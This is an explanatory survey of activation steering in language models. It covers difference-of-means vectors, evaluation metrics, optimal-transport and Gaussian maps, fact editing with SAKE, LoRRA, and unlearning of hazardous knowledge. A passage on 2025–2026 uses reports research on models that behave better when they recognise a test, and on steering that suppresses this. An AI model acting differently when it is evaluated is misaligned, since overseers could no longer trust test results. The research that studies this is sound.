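# Defining activation steering as transport between activation distributions

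## Steering a language model by editing its activations

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, which are the values learned in training, stay the same, so engineers can switch steering on for one request and off for the next. The more familiar ways to change a model's behaviour are to reword the prompt or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers on steering and closely related methods, most of them less than a year old at the time.

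### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

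An activation here is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token, so it is identified by its layer and token position. Its length depends on the model: 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL (2019) and 2,560 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-3. Papers on steering often call each of these numbers a neuron. The vectors carry a great deal of information about the computation, but a person cannot understand them by looking at the raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

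Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so changing the activations at a middle layer affects the model's output. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used this to steer GPT-2-XL with a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on the prompt "weddings" and on a blank prompt, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then added the difference at a chosen layer while the model continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". The edit had an effect even at the first of the 48 layers. The effect was strongest at the sixth layer, where more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the edit, and it declined at later layers.

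### A recipe for less toxic text

A single pair of prompts is a crude way to specify a behaviour, and most later work uses large sets of examples. Toxic language is the usual test case. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) describe the full procedure in *GAPS*.

They start from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. Openings that score 0.5 or more count as toxic and those below 0.2 as non-toxic. The researchers reserve 500 toxic prompts for the test and take 5,000 other examples from each class. The toxic examples are the source, the behaviour to steer away from, and the non-toxic ones are the target. They run every example through the model and record an activation at layer 15. Averaging each set, number by number, gives two mean vectors, and the steering vector is the difference of means:

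v = μ_target − μ_source

While the model writes, the procedure replaces the activation h of the latest token at layer 15 with

h' = h + αv

and the remaining layers carry on from h'. The edit costs one vector addition per token. The number α is the strength.

The choice of token and layer matters a good deal in this recipe. Many methods record the last token of each example, but Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, average over all the tokens, which they found more robust. *LinEAS* (2025) reports that two existing methods, applied at one type of normalization layer, left two of the models slightly more toxic than before.

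Setting the strength α to 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and setting it to 1 moves the average source activation exactly to the target mean. Values above 1 are also possible and common in practice. Turner and colleagues give 3 to 15 as typical for their method. The best value also varies between models. When Rodríguez and colleagues tested a method that adds a vector taken from a linear classifier, the best strength was 8 on one model and 3 on another. Researchers usually find α by trying a range of values.

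Changing the strength α at which a steering vector is added can change which behaviour the model shows, as well as how strongly it shows it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths.

### What the mean leaves out

The 5,000 toxic examples give 5,000 points in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and the non-toxic examples give another 5,000. Each set is a cloud of points sampled from a distribution. The mean gives the cloud's centre, but not how wide the cloud is, in which directions it stretches, or whether it is two clouds with a gap between them.

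Adding the same vector to every point moves a cloud without changing its shape. If the source and target clouds have the same shape, a shift at α = 1 makes them coincide. If their shapes differ, the shift aligns only their centres. In an invented example, one neuron's values average 4 with a standard deviation of 2 on toxic text, and 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on non-toxic text. The difference of means is −4, so the shift moves a value of 4 to 0, as intended. But it moves a value of 8, which is high but not extreme for toxic text, to 4, which is eight standard deviations from the non-toxic average. It also moves a value of 0, which was already ordinary for non-toxic text, to −4.

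Rodríguez and colleagues found this mismatch in Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, where the standard deviations of activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences differ. They warn that a constant shift can overshoot or undershoot and leave activations outside the range the model worked with in training, which may damage its output. Measuring the extent of any damage requires examining the output itself.

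### Measuring the result

Researchers measure toxicity with a classifier, a separate model that scores text. Fereidouni and colleagues generate ten continuations for each of their 500 test prompts, and a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa labels each one toxic or not. The toxicity rate is the share labeled toxic, which was 6.52% for Gemma-3 without steering. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) instead uses the scoring service Perspective API, counts any score above 0.5 as toxic, and also averages the highest score from each prompt. Rates from different set-ups are not comparable. For unsteered Gemma2-2B, for example, Rodríguez and colleagues got 4.17% from a classifier and 13.42% from a language model acting as judge.

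Breaking a model is an easy way to get a low toxicity rate. A model that outputs only commas produces no toxic text but is useless. A drop in toxicity is therefore meaningful only if the model still writes sensible text and retains its knowledge, so papers report other measures alongside toxicity.

The most common measure is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Representation Surgery* (2024) shows why perplexity should be reported with the toxicity rate. One variant of its edit, applied to all activations instead of only the toxic ones, cut toxicity more than any other method in the comparison, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text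 from 22.6 to 54.0. The paper left this variant out of the main results for that reason.

Papers on activation steering use "perplexity" for two different measures. In one, the steered model predicts a fixed text, often 20,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and a rise means that steering has damaged its general ability to model language. In the other, a separate unsteered model predicts the text that the steered model wrote, and a rise suggests that the writing has become odd. The second measure can be misleading because repetitive text is easy to predict, so some papers also measure how varied the output is.

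MMLU tests knowledge with a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Most papers report the share of correct answers. Fereidouni and colleagues report the probability the model gives to the correct option, which detects smaller drops in performance.

Rodríguez and colleagues give all of these figures for their own version of the difference-of-means shift, applied to Gemma2-2B at α = 1:

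| Measure | Unsteered | With the mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, by classifier | 4.17% | 0.54% |
| Toxic continuations, by a judge model | 13.42% | 4.10% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences | 13.98 | 14.21 |
| Perplexity of the generated text, under a separate model | 6.68 | 7.59 |
| MMLU accuracy | 53.1% | 51.6% |

Toxicity falls to about an eighth of its original level on one measure and to less than a third on the other. Perplexity rises by under 2% on Wikipedia but by about 14% on the model's own writing, so the Wikipedia figure alone would understate the edit's side effects.

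Some studies have a judge model rate the coherence of answers directly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (not valid language) through 50 (rambling) to 100 (no sign of confusion). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a judge model rates answers as less coherent as uniform steering towards honesty or compassion gets stronger.

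Stronger steering thus changes behaviour more but lowers quality, as *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out, and a method can look better than another merely because someone ran it at a higher strength. A fair comparison holds the loss of quality fixed. Fereidouni and colleagues try many strengths for each method and report the lowest toxicity it reaches while perplexity stays within 5%, and the MMLU score within 3%, of the unsteered model's.

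Perplexity and MMLU measure only some of the side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one often shifts many others. Strengthening behaviour A may also strengthen B, even when strengthening B weakens A. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, the concepts must overlap, so editing one will disturb the concepts that overlap with it. How serious this is remains unsettled. Wehner and colleagues conclude that steering tends not to degrade capabilities strongly, but they also list preserving general capabilities among the things that must improve before steering is usable in practice.

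### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent interest comes from safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users, so the test may not show how the model behaves in deployment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code when it appeared to be under evaluation. They then suppressed this habit with a steering vector computed from the model before this training, and the model behaved under evaluation as it would in deployment. Anthropic ran steering experiments on test awareness before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Hua describes in *Tim Hua's Shortform*.

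Steering results need good controls. According to the news site gentic.news, the UK AI Security Institute repeated the steering procedure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that vectors meant only as controls changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors designed to affect test awareness. If this finding holds up, a change in behaviour after steering is weak evidence that the chosen direction caused it.

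Steering also helps researchers study how a model works internally. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open-weight models with the fixed vectors that individual neurons inside a layer add to the activation. They found that this works about as well as trained methods, without any training.

At least one laboratory has planned to use activation steering in a product. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use steering vectors, among other methods, to limit Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models, and that users would not be able to see this. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and reports that Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguards within 48 hours, after an angry public response. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The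 changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

### The missing objective

Steering requires deciding what counts as a good edit, and the difference-of-means method offers little guidance. It aligns two averages, leaves the strength of the edit to trial and error, and relies on tests of the finished text to reveal any damage. Fereidouni and colleagues want to change the activation no more than the steering objective requires, which is sensible but assumes that the objective has been specified. One proposal is to find the map that turns the whole source distribution into the target distribution with the least total movement. Another is to train the edit to reproduce chosen activations, with a penalty on other changes. These objectives can send the same activation to different places, which leaves open which one should define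 a good edit.

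## Steering as a least-cost map between two distributions

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. It dates to 1781, when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how workers should move earth from where they dig it to where they need it with the least total effort. In steering, the earth corresponds to the source activations and its final arrangement to the target distribution.

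### The definition

Let p be the source distribution and q the target distribution. A steering map T takes an activation x and returns an edited activation T(x). The transport definition chooses the map that solves this problem:

minimize the average of ‖x − T(x)‖² over x drawn from p, subject to T#p = q

The quantity ‖x − T(x)‖² is the squared distance between the old and new activations, which is the sum of the squared changes in each neuron. T#p is the pushforward of p under T, the distribution obtained by drawing activations from p and applying T to each one. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) defines the pushforward's share in any region of activation space as the share of p that T sends there. The constraint requires these shares to match q's in every region, which is much stricter than requiring the two averages to match.

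The constraint allows source activations to be paired with target activations in different ways, and the cost determines which pairing to use. Suppose the source consists of two equally likely values, 1 and 2, and the target of 4 and 6. Sending 1 to 4 and 2 to 6 satisfies the constraint at an average cost of (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. Sending 1 to 6 and 2 to 4 also satisfies it, but at a higher average cost of (25 + 4)/2 = 14.5. With 5,000 distinct points on each side, as in the toxicity recipe, there are 5,000 factorial permitted pairings.

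In one dimension, the least-cost map preserves order. It sends the lowest tenth of the source values to the lowest tenth of the target values, the next tenth to the next tenth, and so on, however finely the values are divided.

### Transport plans, and when a map exists

A map sends each activation to exactly one place, so it cannot split a point between two destinations. This can make the constraint impossible to satisfy. For example, if researchers record 5,000 source activations and 4,000 target activations, each source point carries 1/5,000 of the total weight, but each target point must receive 1/4,000, the weight of one and a quarter source points.

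The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle by allowing points to split. In this version the solution is a transport plan: a table with a row for each source point and a column for each target point, where each entry is the amount sent from one to the other. Each row must add up to the weight of its source point, and each column to the weight of its target point. For continuous distributions, the plan becomes a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x follows p and y follows q. The lowest achievable cost defines the Wasserstein distance W₂:

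W₂(p, q)² = the minimum, over all plans, of the average of ‖x − y‖²

Every map that satisfies Monge's constraint is a plan that never splits a point, so the minimum transport cost over plans is no higher than the minimum over maps. *Entropic Optimal Transport between Unbalanced Gaussian Measures has a Closed Form* (2020) restates the known result that the two minimums are equal if the source has a density, meaning that its probability is spread out, with none on single points or surfaces.

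Brenier's theorem gives conditions under which an optimal map exists. As Peyré states them, the cost is squared distance, both distributions have finite variance, and the source has a density. The optimal map is then unique, apart from differences on sets of zero probability, and is the gradient of a convex function. Being such a gradient is the many-dimensional counterpart of preserving order, and it rules out needless twisting. For example, rotating a round cloud of points about its centre reproduces the same cloud but moves nearly every point, whereas leaving the points in place has zero cost.

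If the source distribution has no density, a least-cost map may not exist, even when many maps satisfy the constraint. In one of Peyré's examples, the source is a vertical line segment and the target is two parallel segments, one a unit to the left and one a unit to the right. The least-cost plan splits the mass at every point in half and sends one half straight left and the other straight right, for a cost of 1. A map can instead cut the source into thin slices and send them alternately left and right, stretching each to fill the gaps. Its cost approaches 1 as the slices get thinner, but no map has a cost of exactly 1.

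Recorded activations do not meet the conditions of Brenier's theorem because they are discrete. This is true of any finite sample, and *Representation Surgery* acknowledges in a footnote that it is true even of the full set of activations a model could compute from text. Peyré warns that the exact map may be unstable for such data, and that a plan or a fitted approximation often works better. In practice, researchers assume a convenient shape for the two distributions and solve the problem for that shape.

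### The map between two Gaussians

The most convenient shape is the Gaussian, or bell curve, because the optimal map has a formula. In one dimension, with means μ_source and μ_target and standard deviations σ_source and σ_target, the map is

T(x) = μ_target + (σ_target/σ_source)(x − μ_source)

The map subtracts the source mean from x, multiplies the result by σ_target/σ_source, and adds the target mean. Its cost is (μ_target − μ_source)² + (σ_target − σ_source)².

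If the source has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the least-cost map is T(x) = 5 + 2(x − 2), and its cost is 3² + 1² = 10. The table compares this map with a shift by 3 and with a map that matches the target's mean and standard deviation but reverses the order of the values.

| Map | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Resulting mean | Resulting standard deviation | Cost |
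|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: x + 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Transport: 5 + 2(x − 2) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Reversal: 5 − 2(x − 2) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 18 |

The shift has the lowest transport cost of the three, but it violates the constraint because it leaves the standard deviation at 1. Correcting the spread adds one unit to the cost. The reversal also satisfies the constraint, but its cost is nearly twice the minimum needed to do so.

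The map can also be applied at partial strength α, which moves the activation to (1 − α)x + αT(x), a point on the straight line from x to T(x). At α = 0.5, the example's source becomes a Gaussian with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1.5, both halfway to the target's values. A plain shift at half strength would also give a mean of 3.5 but would leave the standard deviation at 1.

For whole activation vectors, covariance matrices take the place of the standard deviations. A covariance matrix Σ records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. The optimal map is

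T(x) = μ_target + A(x − μ_source), where A = Σ_source^(−1/2) (Σ_source^(1/2) Σ_target Σ_source^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_source^(−1/2)

The matrix A stretches and squeezes the source distribution so that its covariance equals the target's. Many matrices do this, including versions of the reversal above, but only A is symmetric and positive definite, which is the condition for least cost.

The matrix A lets the edit to one neuron depend on the value of another. Suppose that two neurons vary independently in the source, each with variance 1, and that in the target each has variance 1.25 and their covariance is 1. Then A has 1s on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. If an activation is 1 above the source mean on the first neuron and at the mean on the second, the map moves it to 1 above the target mean on the first and 0.5 above on the second. If neither distribution had any correlation between neurons, A would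 only rescale each neuron separately, which is the idea behind per-neuron maps.

If the two covariance matrices are equal, the expression for A collapses to the identity matrix, and the map becomes

T(x) = x + (μ_target − μ_source)

This is the difference of means at α = 1. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) and *One Vector or Many?* (2026) both use this fact to describe ordinary steering vectors as a special case of optimal transport. The shift is the optimal map whenever the target is a shifted copy of the source, even if the distributions are not Gaussian. The full Gaussian map can shift and stretch a cloud, but it cannot, for example, split one cluster into two. Abdullaev and colleagues propose clustered maps for clouds with several clusters.

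### From concept erasure to steering

*Representation Surgery* brought the Gaussian map to language-model steering in 2024, starting from concept erasure, which edits activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a concept such as a person's gender. *LEACE* (2023) proved that erasure succeeds against linear classifiers if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Linear classifiers score an activation by a weighted sum of its neurons, and erasure succeeds when none of them can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss function.

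However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank two groups correctly more often than chance when their mean scores are equal. In an invented example, one group's scores are −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the other group's scores are all 0. Both means are 0, but a member of the second group outscores a random member of the first three times out of four.

Many edits equalize the means, including one that sets every activation to zero, so *LEACE* looks for the one that changes activations least. The solution rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling.

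Erasure is a poor fit for toxicity because a model that cannot tell toxic from non-toxic text may go on writing toxic text, perhaps more of it. *Representation Surgery* therefore keeps the equal-means condition but moves only the source activations, leaving the target activations in place. It considers affine edits, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a fixed vector. Among the affine edits that bring the source mean to the target mean, adding the difference of means to every source activation gives the smallest average squared change.

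Any edit that matches the means must move activations by μ_target − μ_source on average. The average squared distance moved is at least the squared length of this average movement, and the two are equal only if every activation moves by the same vector. This holds for non-affine edits too. Adding the difference of means to every activation, which researchers had done without this justification, is therefore the smallest edit when only the means must match.

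EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a blog post that *Representation Surgery* cites as concurrent work, reached a closely related result for erasure. If each activation's group is known and the groups are equally large, the linear erasure with the smallest mean squared change moves each group halfway towards the other. This change is half as large as when one group moves the whole way, but it leaves the source activations short of the target. The post also warns that an edit that depends on the group label can leave traces that a nonlinear network can use. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI suspects that the method is safer on a frozen model, as in steering, because the model cannot adapt to these traces.

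The second result in *Representation Surgery* requires the edited source to match the target's covariance as well as its mean. The affine edit that does this while moving activations least is the Gaussian transport map given above. This holds for any two distributions with full-rank covariances, Gaussian or not. But matching the mean and covariance reproduces the entire target distribution only for Gaussians and a few related families. For other distributions, the map is the best affine edit for matching those two statistics, though it does not meet the transport definition.

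According to an appendix to the paper, the matching conditions alone determine the map and the cost is irrelevant. This is wrong, because the reversal in the table also matches both mean and spread, and only the cost rules it out. The paper's formula is still correct.

After a plain shift, source activations may still lie closer to one another than to target activations, so a method that looks at neighbours could identify which group an activation came from. The Gaussian map also matches covariances, which guarantees that the average squared distance between two mapped source activations equals the average squared distance between a mapped source activation and a target activation.

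### Tests on biographies and toxic text

The first test examined information in activations and did not involve generating text. It used the Bios dataset, which contains short biographies from the web labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. The researchers encoded each biography with a language model and took a single vector from the model's last layer. A small classifier predicted gender from these vectors with 96.8% accuracy, and the researchers moved the vectors it classified as male towards the female distribution. Then they trained a new classifier to predict profession. For each profession, they calculated the difference between men and women in how often this classifier recognized it correctly. The gender gap is the root mean square of these differences over all professions.

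| Edit | BERT-base: gap | BERT-base: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama2-7b: gap | Llama2-7b: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE erasure | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Means matched | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Means and covariances matched | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

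Matching means does about as well as erasure, as the theory would suggest, since both make the group means equal. Matching covariances as well reduces the gap further in all three models, but lowers accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points compared with matching means alone. It also mixes the groups more thoroughly, with about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours sharing its gender, as expected by chance in this dataset.

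A second experiment, on tweets, gave weaker support for the covariance step. The researchers predicted sentiment from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated in the data. In the most skewed setting, where 95% of the African-American English tweets had positive sentiment, the gap between dialects was 0.193 without an edit, 0.069 with the shift and 0.086 with the covariance map. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 64.7% with either edit, according to the paper's appendix. Some loss is expected, because dialect itself predicts sentiment in data this skewed. The covariance step brought no consistent benefit on the tweets, so its value on Bios may depend on how the groups differ.

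For the toxicity test, the researchers fitted both maps on online comments with human toxicity labels, using GPT-2 large's last-layer activations at the last token of each comment. During generation, they edited an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and Perspective API scored their toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. They used the larger GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of the generated text.

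| Edit | Activations edited | Expected maximum toxicity | Share scored toxic | Perplexity of generated text | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Means matched | source only | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Means and covariances matched | source only | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Means matched | all | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
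| Means and covariances matched | all | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

When applied only to source activations, the covariance map reduces toxicity more than the shift does but also makes the text less fluent, so it may not offer a better tradeoff. The shift applied to all activations reaches almost the same toxicity as the covariance map applied only to source activations, with slightly worse perplexity on the generated text and slightly better perplexity on Wikipedia. Much of the covariance map's apparent advantage could therefore come from a stronger intervention rather than a better tradeoff. The experiments did not vary the strength of either map, which would have separated these two explanations.

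The worked example helps to explain the damage in the last row. A map that stretches the source overshoots badly when the input needed no edit. The map 5 + 2(x − 2) is correct for source values, but it sends 5, which is already the target mean, to 11. The plain shift would send it to 8.

Better methods than either edit already existed. DExperts, which adjusts the model's predictions using extra models trained on toxic and non-toxic text, reached a maximum toxicity of 0.21 at a perplexity of 27.15, both better than the covariance map's. Further training GPT-2 on non-toxic text gave a maximum toxicity of 0.27 and a perplexity of 30.27, close to the covariance map's result. The two affine edits are attractive because they need no additional training of the model.

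### Editing single facts with SAKE

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same Gaussian map to the narrower task of changing one fact that a model has learned, such as who is president of the United States. Existing methods usually fit the change to a single prompt, and it often fails to carry over to rewordings of that prompt or to consequences of the new fact. *SAKE* instead treats the fact as a distribution of prompts.

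For each edit, a language model such as GPT-4 writes about 100 paraphrases of the fact, each stopping where the answer should come. For some tests it also writes prompts about consequences of the fact, such as "The son of the US president is". The researchers run these prompts through the model and record the final layer's activation at the last token. These activations form the source distribution. To get the target distribution, they run the same prompts again after an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. They then fit the Gaussian map between the two sets. For a new prompt, SAKE measures its distance from the centre of the source prompts and applies the map only if that distance is below a threshold. The map edits the activation just before the model chooses its next word. Each fact has its own map, so engineers can delete one edit with little effect on the others.

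The researchers compared this with a plain shift under the same threshold on the first 2,000 edits of Counterfact, a benchmark of deliberately altered facts. They also ran ROME, which rewrites some of the model's weights.

| Method | GPT2-XL: original prompt | GPT2-XL: paraphrases | Llama 2-7b: original prompt | Llama 2-7b: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shift | 85.1% | 35.5% | 91.1% | 40.7% |
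| SAKE | 97.0% | 84.9% | 97.7% | 82.0% |
| ROME | 99.6% | 73.7% | 100.0% | 68.2% |

SAKE's advantage over the shift is large on paraphrases. On a second benchmark, which tests consequences of an edit, the advantage varies with the model and the type of question. For questions that combine the edited fact with a second relation, GPT2-XL scored 50.0% with SAKE and 47.9% with the shift, while Llama 2-7b scored 44.3% and 20.8%. For questions that use another name for the subject, the difference was two or three points in both models.

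These maps use covariances estimated from few activations. GPT2-XL's activations have 1,600 dimensions, but a sample of 100 can vary in at most 99 directions, so the raw covariance matrices have no inverse and the formula for A fails. Scialanga and colleagues handle this by adding a regularization constant to the diagonal of both matrices, 0.01 for GPT2-XL and 0.5 for Llama 2-7b. In any direction that neither sample covers, the two adjusted covariances are then equal, and the map is a plain shift. Any gain over a plain shift must therefore come from the limited number of directions that the prompts do cover.

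SAKE also worked when the prompt disputed the new fact. Across 150 edits, GPT2-XL gave the new answer 98.7% of the time with SAKE, compared with 33.3% with ROME and 4.0% when the researchers simply stated the new fact in the prompt. SAKE applies the edit after the model has processed the whole prompt, so an objection in the prompt is unlikely to undo it. For the same reason, a user would find it hard to correct a wrong edit.

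Whether a prompt is edited depends on the threshold, not the transport map, so the threshold largely determines how an edit affects other facts. Raising it applies the edit to more paraphrases, but also to more prompts that it should not change. On Counterfact's unrelated prompts, SAKE kept the original behaviour 84.5% of the time in GPT2-XL, slightly more than ROME's 82.7%, but in Llama 2-7b ROME did better, at 93.5% against 85.6%.

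### What the definition leaves open

The transport cost, squared Euclidean distance, weights movement in every neuron equally, but the constraint doesn't require this. If the map only has to match means, the choice of weighting doesn't matter, because the plain shift minimizes the cost under any weighting. If it also has to match covariances, a different weighting generally gives a different map. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) observes that the two endpoint distributions do not specify how activations should move between them, and it poses the transport problem on a sphere instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether Euclidean distance tracks damage to the model.

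Each layer has its own source and target distributions, so it has its own optimal map, and the definition provides no way to compare maps across layers. *Representation Surgery* and SAKE both edit the last layer, where the change can affect the output directly but no later layer can process it. Other methods edit several places at once. *Steering by Influence* (2026) reports that Rodríguez and colleagues edit after normalization steps in Google's Gemma models and after certain matrix multiplications in Llama models.

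The distributions depend on which tokens' activations count as samples. Both affine methods use the last token of each example, and *Representation Surgery* suggests that its modest toxicity results may come from fitting the map on last tokens and then applying it at every step of generation. Rodríguez and colleagues average over all tokens, which also changes the distributions, since an average varies less than the values that go into it. Suppose one neuron's values are independent across tokens and have a standard deviation of 2 in both toxic and non-toxic text. If the toxic examples are 4 tokens long and the non-toxic ones 16, the averages have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The fitted map would halve the spread, even though individual tokens have the same spread in both kinds of text.

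The constraint T#p = q assumes that the map is applied to every source activation and nothing else. Activations aren't labeled during generation, so a rule is needed to select which ones to edit, and its mistakes change the resulting distribution. In the worked example, the nearest-mean rule edits values below 3.5. It would miss about 7% of source values and edit about 23% of target values, which need no change. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* adds a different kind of gate, which leaves an activation unchanged if it lies where the recorded examples give little support.

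## Steering by regularized reconstruction

"Regularized reconstruction" describes two training objectives. Both fit activations to target values by squared error and add a penalty, but they differ in their target values and in what they penalize.

One objective fits activations to targets. Researchers pick a set of inputs on which the model should change and a set on which it should stay the same. They choose a target activation t(s) for each input s in the first set, and then train the model, or a vector added to it, to minimize

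average of ‖h_new(s) − t(s)‖² over the inputs to change + λ × average of ‖h_new(s) − h_orig(s)‖² over the inputs to keep

Here h_orig(s) and h_new(s) are the activations before and after training. The target term drives the change. The λ term is the retention penalty, which keeps activations on the other inputs close to their original values. A larger λ preserves those activations better but makes the change harder to achieve.

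The other objective trains a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activation h from a small number of learned directions, called features. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation, the network minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × the number of features in use

Steering then means raising or lowering one feature. The transport definition constrains the distribution of edited activations. Target fitting instead gives each input its own target, and the autoencoder's loss does not depend on the desired behaviour.

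### LoRRA and the contrast vector

Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), from *Representation Engineering* (2023), is an early version of target fitting that builds on contrast vectors. A contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations on the same text under two opposite prompts, for example one asking for honest answers and one for dishonest answers. Unlike a difference of means, it depends on the input. *Representation Engineering* found it much more effective than a fixed vector, but it requires extra runs of the model for every input. Changing several layers also requires computing the vectors one layer at a time, because an edit at one layer alters the activations at the next.

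LoRRA moves this cost into training. It attaches small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to the model's attention weights and leaves the original weights frozen. For each training text, the frozen model produces three activations: one with a neutral prompt, one with the positive prompt and one with the negative prompt. The target is

t = h_neutral + α(h_positive − h_negative)

with the option of adding a fixed vector too. The adapters learn to produce this target when the model sees only the neutral prompt. The loss counts only the tokens of the response.

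In an invented example with two neurons, the neutral activation is (2, 1), the positive one is (3, 1) and the negative one is (1, 0). The contrast vector is (2, 1), so with α = 0.5 the target is (3, 1.5).

LoRRA has no separate retention penalty, but its target gives some protection. The target differs from the original activation only by the contrast vector, so the loss penalizes every other change on the training texts. Those texts are general instructions and responses, which suits a trait like honesty that should apply everywhere, but not a change that should affect only some inputs.

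Engineers can merge the trained adapters into the model, which then runs at its normal speed. Because LoRRA changes weights, it is, strictly speaking, fine-tuning rather than steering. The unlearning and rerouting methods below also change weights, but their objective works for training a steering vector too.

### Retention penalties in unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact, so it needs a retention penalty. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version of the paper also proposed an unlearning method, contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT). CUT's target is the model's original activation plus a multiple of a contrast vector. This vector is the model's activation when told it is a novice at a subject such as penetration testing, minus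 its activation when told it is an expert.

The inputs to change were biology papers and code repositories related to the hazardous topics, and the inputs to keep came from Wikipedia. The researchers had also collected harmless texts on the same subjects, but found that using these as the inputs to keep worked less well because the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. The penalty therefore did not directly protect the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous knowledge.

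| Test | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B with CUT | Yi-34B | Yi-34B with CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Guessing scores 25% on the hazardous questions, so CUT removed most of the measured knowledge. The side effects were small on Zephyr but larger on Yi, which lost almost four points on MMLU. Of three existing unlearning methods, the one that worked best on hazardous biology left Zephyr at 45.2% on those questions and reduced its MMLU score to 53.7%.

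Later papers credit the same work with a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives RMU's target as cu, where u is a random direction fixed in advance and c sets the length. Every token in the hazardous texts gets this target, whatever the model originally computed for it. The retention penalty is the same as CUT's.

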